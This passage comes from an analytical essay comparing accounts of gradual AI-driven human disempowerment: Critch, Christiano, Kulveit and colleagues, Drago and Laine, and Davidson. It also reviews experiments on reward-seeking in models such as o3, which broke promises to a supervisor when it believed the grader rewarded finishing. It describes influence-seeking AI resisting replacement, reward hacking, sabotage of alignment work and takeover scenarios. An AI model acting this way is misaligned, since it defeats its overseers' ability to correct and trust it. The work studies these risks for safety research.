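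One commenter suggested that Christiano and Critch disagreed about how hard the check-ins are. If a small team can do one in a couple of days, the system is only slightly misaligned, and skipping check-ins is a choice made under pressure. But the system was badly misaligned to begin with if each check-in takes a large share of the effort that went into training it. The commenter guessed that Christiano expected check-ins to get harder as AI improves, while Critch expected them to stay fairly easy but become too slow for the market. On this reading, Christiano's story is also a warning to Critch, since people in it keep checking and the checks work only for a while.

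### Could aligned AI arrange the missing deal?

Kosoy then restated Critch's position as an argument. Any method of aligning an AI system with its principal will make the system somewhat less capable. In a competitive market, systems that can't cooperate will either go out of business or give up alignment to regain the lost capability. Systems that can cooperate will make deals that let all of them stay aligned. Researchers should therefore work out how to build cooperative AI.

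Kosoy saw merit in this but objected that people with AI systems that do what their principals want could ask those systems to design the cooperative ones. Even an uncooperative system would have a reason to make itself cooperative if it thought its rivals might do the same. Solving single-single alignment might therefore be nearly enough, although Kosoy added that the question needed more research.

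The reply is strong if aligned systems arrive before competition weakens their alignment. In Critch's scenario, though, the boards start trading alignment away early, so the systems Kosoy would ask for help may already be operating without check-ins. Even with a design for cooperation, rival boards would have to want it, check that the others were keeping to it, and get it past the competition authorities. Capable AI could help with much of that, and another commenter argued that honest AI advisers would alert the major powers in time to prevent these catastrophes.

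Critch personally estimated at least a 10% chance that humans will go extinct this century through a race in which two or more cultures steadily give up control of their technology. He gave at most about a 3% chance to a world takeover by a single agency. He said both estimates had fallen significantly over about three years, because AI research culture had come to allow more discussion of bad outcomes and governments were pressing to regulate the tech industry.

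Another commenter told a version of the war story in which the AI systems mean well. Military leaders wrongly believe that their systems are good at strategy. The systems make hair-trigger threats, explain them honestly and sincerely recommend them, and a war starts and moves too fast for anyone to stop. The reply was that systems powerful enough to be given such a job should be able to forecast the risk. The story shows that a catastrophe is conceivable without bad intentions on any side, but the cause is incompetence as much as competition.

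### Alignment as a matter of degree

Critch thought that part of the disagreement came from the word "aligned". Christiano seemed to use it as a yes-or-no label, while Critch used it for a quantity that research can increase. Critch argued that treating a number very close to 1 as exactly 1 is dangerous, because 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is nearly zero, while 1 remains 1.

The arithmetic is right. The result is about 3.7 × 10⁻⁴⁴. Whether it describes AI systems depends on how their errors combine.

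Errors compound when each step builds on the previous one and nothing corrects them. Suppose an AI system designs its successor and passes on 99.99% of what its principal wanted, and each successor does the same. Half of the original intention is gone after about 6,900 generations, and practically all of it after a million. A long chain of delegation, in which each system instructs the next, could lose the intention in the same way.

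By contrast, if a million separate decisions each have a 99.99% chance of being right and none affects the others, about 100 will go wrong and 999,900 will be fine. One shop's pricing mistake doesn't make the next shop's pricing worse. But if any one mistake could be impossible to recover from, such as one that ends civilization, what matters is the chance of getting through all million decisions without an error, which is again 3.7 × 10⁻⁴⁴.

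Correction changes the result even in a chain. Suppose that people hold a check-in every so often and that it fully restores the original intention. The lowest level that alignment reaches then depends only on how long they wait:

| Steps between check-ins | Share of the intention left just before each one |
|---|---|
| 100 | 99% |
| 1,000 | 90% |
| 10,000 | 37% |
| 1,000,000 | practically none |

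With a check-in every 100 steps, the system can run forever without falling below 99%. Critch's multiplication is therefore a good description of a world where correction has stopped, and his story about the boards gives one reason it might stop. Christiano's story gives another, in which people keep correcting but can only correct what they can measure, so the rest of the drift compounds as if nobody were checking.

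An AI system might also help correct itself. If it is aligned well enough to want its remaining faults fixed, it will help people find them, and small errors will shrink instead of growing. Critch considered this possibility, which he called a "basin of convergence" around perfect alignment, but he doubted that the basin was wide or that anyone could define it without reference to how the other parties were bargaining.

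Christiano was willing to treat alignment as a matter of degree, though he thought it was too messy to reduce to a single number. This didn't change his conclusion, because he thought the story was risky exactly to the extent that its systems were misaligned. They knew they could have done something much better for their owners and didn't care. On a scale of alignment, a chief executive that fails to carry out 0.01% of the board's wishes through honest misunderstanding would get the same score as one that ignores 0.01% of them on purpose, but only the first has any reason to help put things right.

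### What the exchange settled

Critch and Christiano ended up closer than they began. Critch said the problem was a failure to cooperate on alignment, and that solving it would take skill at both cooperation and alignment. Christiano agreed that an aligned system isn't automatically a good negotiator and that better coordination would help, but he still thought solving intent alignment would be enough to prevent the production web. A commenter who summarized both stories for a newsletter thought each story required failures of both alignment and coordination, and that fixing either would make the story implausible.

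The exchange also exposed a tension in Critch's position. He had argued earlier that companies care so much about reliability that they will work on alignment without much outside help, but in his story they deploy less aligned systems to gain an advantage. Critch replied that companies need only enough reliability to serve their own stakeholders, which is less than keeping humanity safe requires. His position is consistent, but it means that progress on alignment still matters a great deal, because it reduces what a company gives up by making its systems reliable enough to keep humanity safe.

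Critch and Christiano didn't agree on why the least human-friendly organizations would win. Critch imagined two cultures that both want to preserve human values. Inside one, a subculture comes to care mainly about efficiency and power, and its AI systems serve it faithfully. The subculture makes its host culture more productive, so the rival culture copies it. The two subcultures then cooperate better than their hosts do, because their aims are simpler and more alike. Christiano asked for a concrete case. He argued that American and Chinese widget makers, for example, wouldn't give their methods away, since a company that did would lose out to one that sold them. Critch suggested that faster negotiators could still find deals that benefited both sides, but he didn't show why those deals would favor production over people. Christiano also thought that preserving human values would be too small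 a disadvantage to decide the competition.

Near the end, Critch described the production web as misaligned with human culture overall, although each part served the people it dealt with well enough for them to keep it running. Kulveit and colleagues argued something close to this four years later. Critch's stories didn't establish this claim, because the companies in them had hidden objectives. A convincing version would have to start with AI systems that do what their principals ask, then explain why the principals stop asking for things that are good for people or lose their influence over the outcome.

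## The 2025 account: institutions that no longer need people

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, posted on January 28, 2025, Kulveit and colleagues try to give a more convincing version of Critch's argument by starting with institutions instead of machines. They ask why economies, cultures and states have served people tolerably well so far, and whether those reasons would still hold once nobody needed human work.

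### The argument in six claims

The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People live within large systems, such as economies and states, that mostly produce outcomes people want, although nothing guarantees this.
2. People keep these systems in line deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy, and also without trying, because the systems can't run without human labor and thought.
3. If AI replaces that labor and thought, both kinds of influence weaken, and the systems may drift away from what people want.
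4. Where the systems already reward outcomes that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. The systems affect one another, so drift in one makes drift in the others more likely.
6. If they all drift far enough, people will be unable to command resources or influence events, perhaps even to keep themselves alive. That would be an existential catastrophe.

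The first five claims are premises and the last is the conclusion. The premises give reasons to expect drift, but they don't establish how far it would go or that nothing would reverse it.

Some readers reject the argument's starting point. One commenter argued that people have prospered even though these systems were poorly aligned with them. 80,000 Hours concedes that societies fight wars and pollute, but points out that there are now more people, and that they are richer and live longer. The argument can hold either way, because it requires only that things get much worse once institutions stop depending on people.

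The claim about bad rewards carries over part of Christiano's proxy argument. A payday lender earns most from customers who keep renewing their loans. A human clerk may occasionally tell a desperate customer to stop borrowing, while an AI system told to maximize revenue would offer another loan. In Christiano's version, the measure stands in for something else that people wanted. Here the lender may want the revenue itself, like the furniture chain's shareholders if they want only reported profit.

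The AI systems also do not need a plan or even agency, since a program that sets prices can replace a sales manager without having any goals.

In July 2025 the paper appeared at ICML, a leading machine learning conference, as *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*. ICML uses the label "Position" for papers that argue for a view instead of reporting new results. The conference version is 11 pages long, compared with 19 for the preprint, and its title asserts the risk outright. The new abstract describes AI amplifying "existing misalignments" in society, but its conclusion matches the preprint's word for word.

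### Wages and demand

Wages give people a say in what the economy produces. Suppose a construction company can build either apartments or a datacenter on the same site. The apartments may bring in more money if the people nearby earn good wages, but the datacenter will if AI has taken over their jobs. The company could then stop building homes because they are less profitable, even if it has no dislike of tenants.

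Economists have modeled parts of this. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) assumes that computing power can do all economically valuable work. As computing power grows in the model, wages move toward the cost of the computing power that could do the same job. If $3 of computing could replace an hour of a translator's time, no employer has a reason to pay the translator more than $3 for that hour. Labor's share of national income also falls toward zero.

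That last result is easy to misread as a prediction of poverty. In Restrepo's long run, output is a simple sum of what computing power and people contribute. With hypothetical numbers, and human work held constant:

| Output from computing | Output from people | Labor's share |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 50% |
| 900 | 100 | 10% |
| 9,900 | 100 | 1% |
| 99,900 | 100 | 0.1% |

Workers earn as much in the last row as in the first, but their spending directs a thousandth of the economy instead of half. Kulveit and colleagues call this kind of outcome relative disempowerment, as opposed to absolute disempowerment, in which people can't meet their basic needs.

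Many people might still keep their jobs. Fortune (2026) highlighted Restrepo's suggestion that companies may never automate much of today's work, because growth doesn't depend on it and computing power has more important uses. This would protect employment but not workers' bargaining power, since employers could easily wait out a strike by people whose work isn't essential.

*Artificial General Intelligence and the End of Human Employment* (2025) offers a cruder model, in which human economic power is the human share of all labor income:

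P = (human wage × human labor) ÷ (human wage × human labor + AI wage × AI labor)

Human economic power, P, falls to zero in this model largely because of its assumptions. It assumes that wages fall exponentially as AI takes over, and P is zero by definition when AI does all the labor. It also leaves out income from property, so a retired teacher living on shares in an AI company would count as having no economic power.

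*Artificial Intelligence, the Collapse of Consumer Society, and Oligarchy* (Saint-Paul, 2025) examines how automation could hurt even the owners of AI by leaving the economy with few human customers. In its model, people buy different things as they get richer, and production has increasing returns, so costs per unit fall as output grows. Losing the middle class could then destroy the mass markets that make goods cheap. Owners as a group would have a reason to keep households solvent, unless orders from other automated companies could replace the lost sales. The argument made by Kulveit and colleagues depends on something like that replacement happening.

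### Ideas that no longer need human hosts

The cultural mechanism is less familiar. Religions, songs, political slogans and habits spread because people copy them from one another. An idea that quickly ruins everyone who adopts it leaves no healthy people to pass it on. This limits how harmful a successful idea can be, though only weakly, as the long popularity of smoking shows.

AI can remove that limit by creating, selecting and passing on ideas itself. Suppose a chatbot has a style of conversation that keeps lonely people talking but makes them lonelier. Developers copy the style because it holds users' attention, and later models learn it from text that earlier models wrote. The style can keep spreading even if its users are too miserable to recommend it.

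One commenter doubted that this would disempower people, since they could still choose what to watch and read. Douglas, the paper's second author, replied that he didn't see why that choice would help. Choice can help people avoid material they recognize as bad for them, but it helps less when the harm builds up slowly, because someone can be happy with each video they choose and still regret how they spent the year.

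*Memetic Capture* (2026) extends this part of the argument and claims that the whole decline begins in culture. People form their values through culture and use them to govern the economy and the state, so a distorted culture leads to bad politics, bad regulation and faster adoption of AI. As evidence, the paper says that social media algorithms have already radicalized politics and shifted election results, but it cites only one work, from 2014. In Kulveit and colleagues' account, by contrast, the decline can start in any of the systems.

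### Taxes, soldiers and officials

A state needs its people for money, force and administration. If most tax revenue comes from wages, a government that lets its citizens become sick or uneducated gets poorer. If it orders soldiers to fire on a crowd, they may refuse. Officials can apply a cruel rule leniently, leak it to a newspaper or work slowly.

These people restrain a government even if they never disobey, because rulers have to consider in advance what their staff will put up with. Arresting 50,000 dissidents takes many police officers, clerks and guards, each with friends and relatives. A state with AI officials and robot guards could do it with the cooperation of very few people.

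Citizens might still have the vote, but election results would be harder to enforce if the police, the army and the civil service ran on AI systems that obey whoever holds office. When a president loses an election and refuses to leave, the result takes effect only if those institutions stop taking the president's orders.

### Redistribution moves the burden to the state

Kulveit and colleagues argue that replacing lost wages by taxing AI companies and paying everyone an income would shift the burden of preserving human influence from the economy to politics. The payments would restore people's spending power and with it some of their influence over what companies produce. But people would then depend on the state for their income at a time when the state needed them less than ever.

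That burden falls on a political system that is itself under pressure. AI companies can spend part of their profits on lobbying against the tax. Voters can resist only if they understand what is happening, and they learn about it through media that the same companies may own or supply. Short-sighted policymaking may add to the problem. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) treats it as one way people could lose influence.

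In the critique *Why do we need social singularity?*, the philosopher Petr Jedlička objects that Kulveit and colleagues give a one-sided picture, because they include only feedback that makes matters worse and describe a society sliding toward catastrophe without serious opposition. He argues that real societies interpret events, organize and fight back. He borrows a metaphor from a history of warfare, in which technology opens a door but people decide whether to walk through it.

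The history of industrialization supports Jedlička here. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) recounts how industrialization wrecked traditional ways of life and raised the threat of socialist revolution, and how the advanced economies responded by building welfare states. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that the threat worked because factories and armies needed the people who might revolt. That reply is plausible for a fully automated society, but it barely addresses the decades before full automation, when people would still have most of their bargaining power and growing reasons to use it.

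*Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) uses the same point about timing to urge governments to start taxing AI use before they lose the incentive to look after their citizens.

### The intelligence curse

A narrower version of the argument followed in April 2025 with *The Intelligence Curse*, a series of essays by Drago and Laine (2025). They argue that powerful organizations invest in ordinary people because people bring in money and can affect who stays in power. A government builds schools partly because educated workers pay more tax. Silicon Valley companies offer free meals and laundry because programmers are hard to replace.

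AI that can do all this work would remove the first reason. Drago and Laine compare it to oil, because it takes a lot of capital to produce, a few organizations will probably control it, and the income from it doesn't depend on a productive population. Political scientists call a country that lives on such income a *rentier state*. Many rentier states do worse for ordinary citizens than countries with more varied economies, a pattern known as the resource curse.

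Some people reply that certain jobs are safe because customers will always prefer a human. Most parents would rather have a human teacher, for instance. Drago and Laine answer that this preference doesn't help if the state has no reason to fund schools and the parents have no money to pay fees.

They expect AI to be worse than oil in this respect. Oil runs out eventually, which gives rulers a reason to develop other industries, while AI keeps improving. And an oil state still needs human engineers, officials and soldiers. They suggest watching where governments get their money as a warning sign. In 2022 corporate taxes provided 11.5% of revenue in the average OECD country, whereas oil provides about 30% in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia.

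### Testing the oil comparison

Some oil and mining states fit the argument well. The Democratic Republic of the Congo has untapped minerals worth over $24 trillion, and about 73.5% of its people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024. But the country has also been through long wars, so its poverty can't be blamed on incentives alone.

Oman and Equatorial Guinea make a better comparison. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whose work Drago and Laine discuss, note that both countries were desperately poor around 1970. Each later had one ruler for decades and earned slightly over $8,000 per person from natural resources. Between 1971 and 2010, deaths of young children per thousand births fell from 159 to 9 in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. The token tax paper therefore wrongly lists Oman and Saudi Arabia among countries where most citizens live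 in abject poverty.

Eibl and Hertog explain the difference by the threat of revolt. Rulers who feared an uprising provided public services to prevent one, and the others kept the money. *Crisis without Collapse* (2026), a theoretical paper about capitalism, not AI, models the same logic as a formal game in which the elite gives the population exactly enough to make revolt not worthwhile.

A simplified version with hypothetical numbers shows what AI could change. Suppose a successful revolt would give the people half of national income, a failed one would give them nothing, and either would cost them the equivalent of 5% of national income. If p is the chance of success, they will stay quiet for a share of

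0.5p − 0.05

When the chance of success is 50%, the rulers have to offer 20% of national income. When the chance is 20%, they have to offer only 5%, and when it is 10% or lower, they don't have to offer anything. If AI surveillance and drones reduced the chance from 50% to 20% while AI made the country ten times richer, people would receive two and a half times as much as before, even though they had lost most of their leverage. If the chance fell to 10%, they would get nothing, however rich the country became.

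For this reason, Drago and Laine don't expect revolt to protect people from the intelligence curse. They add that a ruler who makes concessions under threat can take them back once the threat passes. *Crisis without Collapse* describes the usual solution as turning the concessions into institutions, such as the right to vote or a constitutional right to welfare. Across Europe between 1820 and 1938, governments tended to extend the vote when the risk of revolution was high.

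When Norway discovered oil, it had been a stable democracy for decades, with working courts, an honest civil service and a critical press. Its oil fund is now worth over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 per person. Drago and Laine also cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those that were already fairly democratic did not.

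Drago and Laine treat Norway as a narrow path that few countries can follow. That seems too gloomy for established democracies, which, like Norway, have their institutions in place before the new income arrives. But Norway's government still needs its people. It gets most of its revenue from sources other than oil, and Norwegians staff its ministries, courts and army. The evidence from oil states shows that a government can get a large windfall without abandoning its people, but not whether a government that didn't need its people at all would still look after them.

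### Rule by a few people, or by nobody

Drago and Laine's story ends with a small group of owners and officials in control, at least for a while, and everyone else dependent on their charity. Carvalho similarly argues that elites have always depended on other people's labor, skill and military service, and that if AI ends that dependence, they have no reason to support public education or a basic income. Carvalho calls the pressing problem "Humans vs Humans in the wake of AI". In an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi, the researcher Rose Hadshar says that deliberate power grabs, rising economic inequality and a weakening ability to understand the world could reinforce one another. For example, people who have lost economic power are less able to resist.

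These accounts describe power concentration, because some people keep control. Kulveit and colleagues argue that even the owners and officials could lose control. An owner who insists on understanding every decision falls behind one who lets the AI decide. A president who diverts computing power from the army to monuments risks losing to a neighbor who doesn't. Eventually, the people who interfere least keep their wealth and office, but their preferences hardly affect what happens.

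One of the paper's authors conceded in the comments that it perhaps should have covered human power grabs. They also suggested that the slower the change, the less seizing power differs from pursuing growth to avoid being outcompeted. This has some merit, since founding a company can be described either way. But the outcomes differ greatly, because a dictator with a loyal AI system can still change course on a whim and a figurehead can't.

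### The missing scenario

The most detailed objection concerned the step from rule by a few people to rule by no one. In a long comment on the paper, one reader agreed that societies may treat people well partly because they need human labor, but thought the likely result was power concentration or ordinary AI misalignment. The reader asked for a simple story, even a caricature, in which every step is plausible and power ends up with AI systems pursuing something no human wants, rather than with shareholders, dictators or corrupt politicians.

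The commenter wanted the story to start from a world like ours in which AI systems don't tell their makers outrageous lies, nobody gives them strong property rights before people are confident they are aligned, and there is no all-out global war. Under those conditions, shareholders would still own the companies and could spend the profits as they liked. A politician could also win votes by pointing out that people were starving while the country built monuments to machines.

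Douglas was sympathetic and mostly agreed about the three safeguards, but thought serious disempowerment could happen without any of them fully breaking down. Companies do a lot of harm by optimizing ruthlessly, without telling outright lies. AI systems can gain decision-making power in practice without gaining it in law, and Douglas expected the safeguard on AI rights to fail first. Shareholders already have little idea what their companies are doing. And if an executive notices a harmful practice that all the company's rivals share, ending it everywhere is much harder than closing a department.

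The commenter had a good answer to the point about shareholders. Shareholders today know very little about the companies they own, and they still get the profits. Douglas's examples make it plausible that owners will lose track of what their companies do, but not that they will lose the money or the ability to spend it.

Another coauthor sketched a more story-like scenario, in which a government starts using an AI system slightly more capable than people. Some officials want the system's rules to put world peace first and others want them to favor domestic interests, so the rules become a muddle of both. Rival factions keep trying to edit them, and the system ends up promoting the growth of one power structure while everyone else is permanently marginalized. Each step is believable, but that power structure could easily be a faction of people, which the commenter had considered the more likely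 outcome.

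## What each account assumes about AI motives

The government system in that last sketch follows a muddle of rules that rival factions wrote. It neither seeks power nor serves any particular person, so the labels "aligned" and "misaligned" are little help in predicting what it would do. Sorting AI systems by what they pursue makes it easier to find the step at which each account fails.

### Five kinds of system

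Suppose a pension fund for nurses lets an AI system manage its investments.

An influence-seeking system earns good returns to get more money to manage. Part II of Christiano's essay describes this system, and every step of its argument still holds. The 2025 account also holds but adds little, because once the fund depends on a manager that would resist replacement, that dependence is a bigger problem for the nurses than their lost bargaining power.

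A system can also pursue a proxy without seeking power. This one raises the fund's reported value by buying private companies and overvaluing them, which it can do because the fund estimates their worth itself. It doesn't resist if the trustees switch it off. Part II doesn't apply without power-seeking. Part I explains the inflated figures but not why the damage would be permanent, because it assumes AI systems will oppose large-scale repairs, and this one wouldn't. Something else has to prevent repairs, such as dependence on the system or fear of falling behind other funds. The 2025 account includes both, so it explains failures involving this kind of AI well.

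A system might instead obey its user's immediate wishes. The trustees ask for the best return this quarter, and it buys shares in a company that is closing the hospitals where the nurses work. The system is trying to do what the trustees asked, so the 2019 account's opening assumption does not hold. Something like Part I can still happen, though, because what a person asks for today may be a poor proxy for what that person cares about. The 2025 account can explain how the nurses lose influence, but it does not easily explain how the trustees do, since they can order a change of course and the system will carry it out.

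A system that serves the institution works for the fund as an organization. It argues against merging into a cheaper fund even if the nurses would be better off there. Christiano counted growth-obsessed companies among the things that expand their own influence, so a version of Part II can still apply, with the fund as the influence-seeker and the AI serving it faithfully. This kind of system best supports the 2025 account, because the fund can keep growing without any person getting what they want.

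Finally, a system might serve the nurses' considered interests, meaning what they would want if they were well informed and had time to think. The 2019 account again fails at its first assumption. With a single fund, the 2025 account fails soon afterwards, because the system would point out the drift and try to stop it. With many funds, each serving different people, the bargaining failure Critch described is still possible.

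Tom Davidson, a researcher who wrote rough notes on the 2025 paper, doubts that handing decisions to this last kind of system would be bad. He argues that people are selfish and often incompetent, and that refusing to hand over control to AI with better judgment and good motives could be a grave mistake. But his argument is about outcomes, and the nurses could end up with excellent pensions and still have no way to regain control of their decisions.

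### Can mild misalignment last?

Davidson thinks the 2025 account is most distinctive when AI is persistently somewhat misaligned but doesn't seek power. He thinks it becomes the familiar takeover story if alignment is worse, and that its argument fails if AI is very well aligned.

Davidson tried to write the best version of this middle case. In his story, there are about 20 leading AI companies, and hundreds more that adapt their models for particular markets. Anyone who wants to compete has to use AI systems that divert over 99% of the value they produce to worthless projects of their own and return the rest to their owner. People adopt beliefs that excuse this. Some decide that making paperclips may be a good use of resources, and others stop caring about anything more than 20 years away. Davidson found the story coherent but thought cultural change on that scale unlikely.

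He also argues that the middle case is unstable. His premises are roughly these:

1. Gradual disempowerment takes years.
2. During those years, people can put millions of AI systems to work on alignment, each thinking more than 100 times as fast as a human.
3. If those systems are aligned enough to make real progress, their successors will be better aligned and will make more progress.
4. If they make no progress, the likeliest reasons are that they are sabotaging the work or that they care only about their own reward.
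5. Sabotage brings back the power-seeking threat. If the systems care only about reward, they won't cover their tracks, so people will probably notice and try again, ending up with either aligned AI or AI that seeks power.

Davidson offers some replies himself. Keeping AI aligned might carry a permanent cost, or get harder as AI becomes more capable and its work more complex. People might also devote a shrinking share of the economy's effort to the problem.

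A toy model with hypothetical numbers helps to compare the argument with these replies. Let m be the level of misalignment, from 0 (none) to 1 (total). Repairs depend on how much is left to fix and on how well aligned the systems doing the fixing are, so suppose they remove 0.5 × m × (1 − m) each year. Meanwhile, harder tasks add a fixed amount d:

change in m per year = d − 0.5 × m × (1 − m)

| Misalignment added each year (d) | Where m settles after a good start | Starting level above which m keeps rising |
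|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | none below 1 |
| 0.02 | about 0.04 | about 0.96 |
| 0.08 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| above 0.125 | nowhere | any level |

Davidson is right that AI that starts out good enough improves, while AI that starts out too bad gets worse. But the AI that improves becomes perfectly aligned only if new tasks add no new problems. In the third row, misalignment stays at 0.2 forever, without any sabotage, because each year's repairs cancel out the new faults. That is enough to support the 2025 account if the remaining faults are the ones people find hardest to check, such as bad long-term advice.

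Premise 5 is also weaker than it looks. A system that cares only about reward might never deliberately hide anything, but it would still write alignment research that pleases its reviewers, who can be wrong about it for years.

### AI that serves the institution

Jan Kulveit expects that when governments and companies use AI, it will serve the institution rather than any individual in it. Davidson asks why the institution's leaders wouldn't then change the AI's goals, since they would have the formal authority and the technical means to do so if alignment is solved. He finds it hard to see how heads of state and the chief executives of AI companies would end up disempowered.

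The question is hardest to answer for institutions with one person in charge. A founder who holds most of a company's votes can concentrate power by having the company's AI retrained to suit the founder, and a dictator can do the same with an army's AI.

Most democracies wouldn't want a president to be able to rewrite the goals of the army's AI alone, because the president could then use the army to stay in office. A sensible safeguard would make the AI answer to the constitution and require several bodies to approve any change. This protects people from a coup, but it also prevents any single leader from correcting the system if it drifts. People could still correct it together, as they can amend a constitution, so they would lose control only if the procedure stopped working. That could happen if the factions never agreed, or if they all relied on the institution's own AI to explain what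 a change would do.

Another possible answer is that leaders who would change the goals don't keep their jobs. A chief executive who tells the company's AI to give growth less priority may soon be fired. But if the shareholders do the firing, people are still in charge and are getting the growth they asked for.

The idea of institution-serving AI therefore helps explain how everyone could lose control at once, though mainly in organizations where many people can block a change. It doesn't address Davidson's argument when a small group has firm control. He guesses that the disempowerment of all humans despite solved alignment is about a tenth as likely as extreme power concentration or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

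### Do training runs produce reward-seekers?

The motive researchers have tested for is related to influence-seeking but not the same. In *reinforcement learning*, an automated grader scores a model's attempts, and training makes high-scoring behavior more common. A model could learn to do the task, or to work out what the grader rewards and do that. The two look identical as long as the grader rewards the right things.

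*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes reward-seeking from other motives by changing what a model believes about its grader. The researchers trained two copies of the same model on thousands of invented documents, such as style guides and meeting transcripts. One copy read that the grader prefers double quotation marks in computer code while users prefer single ones, and the other read the reverse. The more each copy then follows its supposed grader's preference when writing code, the more the model is seeking reward.

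The researchers didn't put these claims in the prompt, because a model might not believe them or might realize it was being tested. In one example, a model said it should choose what users want because graders would reward that choice. Christiano had warned that a careless test for good behavior would encourage this kind of gaming.

To check the method, they first trained one model to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified the authority each model was trained to please. An earlier version, which described only one authority's preferences, had failed. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law favored a certain coding style, concluded that the leadership must endorse European law, and adopted the style. Similarly, an AI that serves an institution has to infer what the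 institution wants, and its behavior can change without any decision by the leaders.

The main experiment used copies of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different stages of a training run without safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, later copies sided with the grader more strongly than earlier ones. When the documents set users against leadership, with no grader involved, the preference between the two changed comparatively little.

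A further test was about honesty. The model promised a supervisor something and could finish its task only by breaking the promise. The table shows how often it did:

| Copy of o3 | Documents say the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents say the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

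The late copy already broke the promise at close to the 87% rate before it read any documents. Its behavior changed so much because it learned that the grader rewards honesty.

Højmark and colleagues also tested a version of gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with public weights, that had learned to cheat on tests for reward. It shifted toward the grader by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the ordinary version.

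These striking results cover a narrow range of tasks, mostly coding, where models get a lot of practice at pleasing graders. The researchers also couldn't rule out that something else in the documents favored one authority. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026), a course project, repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published copies from before and after reinforcement learning. The effect didn't appear, so reinforcement learning evidently doesn't turn every model into a reward-seeker.

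The o3 results make it harder to assume, as Davidson does, that people would notice a model that cares only about reward. A reward-seeker that predicts its grader correctly gets full reward, so training doesn't penalize it. If developers catch it misbehaving and train against the misbehavior, it may learn only what graders check in that setting.

### Why some motives spread in training

In *What failure looks like*, influence-seekers survive training because they score well. But surviving isn't the same as spreading. Suppose 10% of a model's attempts involve reasoning about the grader, and each round of training makes every kind of attempt more or less common in proportion to its average score. With hypothetical scores:

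| Score with grader reasoning | Score without it | Share after 10 rounds | Share after 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 66% | 97% |
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 10% | 10% |
| 0.57 | 0.60 | 6% | 4% |

If thinking about the grader raises the score, it comes to dominate. If it does only as well as honest work, as in Christiano's basic argument, it stays as common as it was at the start. If the extra thinking slightly lowers the score, it slowly dies out. The selection argument therefore works only if thinking about the grader has a real advantage or is already common at the start.

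Biologists describe this process with the *Price equation*, which splits the change in a trait's average into two parts. Selection depends on how closely the trait is associated with success, and transmission covers changes in the trait as it passes on. In the table's first row, the selection part for the first round is the covariance of trait and score divided by the average score: 0.018 ÷ 0.62, or about 0.029. The share therefore rises from 10% to 12.9%.

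*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applied the equation to a language model learning to solve grade-school math problems. In one experiment, the researchers tracked three features of the model's internal activity. At the start, one correlated with correct answers, one with wrong answers and one with neither. The researchers held the features themselves fixed, so that only selection could change their averages. The starting correlation matched the direction in which a feature's average moved but not how far, and the equation accurately described the changes. None of these features was a motive, so the experiment supports the equation's account of selection but doesn't show what training selects in more capable systems.

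Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) followed in December with a more general framework. Teun van der Weij wrote the paper with colleagues at Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research. The framework measures the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, and the researchers checked it against several models and training setups. They hope such measurements will give people common ground for comparing and testing the verbal arguments that now dominate the subject, including Christiano's.

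*Physics of RL* uses a simplified mathematical model to study when reward-seeking would spread, and hypothesizes that more varied training makes it more likely. A trick for one kind of task helps only with that kind, whereas thinking about what the grader wants may help with all of them, so each new kind of task is another chance for training to reinforce that habit. In simulations, a habit that started out rarer could still become dominant if the training was varied enough. The result assumes that thinking about reward gives an advantage on average and carries over to new tasks at least as well as ordinary skills do. One commenter objected that the model leaves out how hard each skill is to learn.

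There is some evidence of an advantage in real training. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that its Claude Fable 5 model reasoned about graders more as training went on, often without writing that reasoning down. Suppressing the model's internal representation of the grader lowered its training reward. This seems to fit the table's first row better than its second, at least for reward-seeking.

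### From reward to influence

None of these experiments found a model trying to gain influence over society. The o3 test can't distinguish a model that wants reward for its own sake from one that wants it as a means to something else, such as avoiding modification or gaining influence later, because both would follow the grader in the same way. Only the second kind is the influence-seeker of Part II.

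An AI system's behavior depends heavily on how far ahead it looks. As Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* points out, a classic reward-seeker aims for a high score on the current episode, or task, so a controlling stake in a bank next year would be of no use to it. It might tamper with its own grader, which could do serious harm if the task were running a power grid, but it wouldn't wait for the moment when people could no longer recover.

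A pure reward-seeker also stays under the control of whoever sets its reward, which in practice will usually be a company or a government. They can steer it for good or ill. The late copy of o3 went from breaking 87% of its promises to breaking 9% because its beliefs about what its grader rewards changed. Such a system is closer to the pension manager that inflates its reported value than to the one that collects money to manage. The 2026 evidence therefore supports Part I and the middle case of the 2025 account more directly than it supports Part II.

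The steering works only while the system expects a grader to be there and to judge well. If the grader is easy to fool, the system pursues whatever looks correct. If there is no grader, its behavior has no fixed connection to what its developers wanted. *Physics of RL* notes that the system might still behave well in that case, for example by asking what a good grader would reward.

Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes ways motives like these could lead to human disempowerment, and calls its own analysis speculative. For the o3 results to lead to Christiano's ending, training would also have to produce goals that outlast a single task, in systems with enough real-world power to act on them. *Physics of RL* suggests that the same mathematics could apply to power-seeking, if seeking power helps on enough training tasks. Seeking reward helps on training tasks almost by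 definition, but whether seeking power helps depends on which tasks developers choose. A model trained on fixing software has few chances to learn that seeking power is useful.

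## What each account assumes about human oversight

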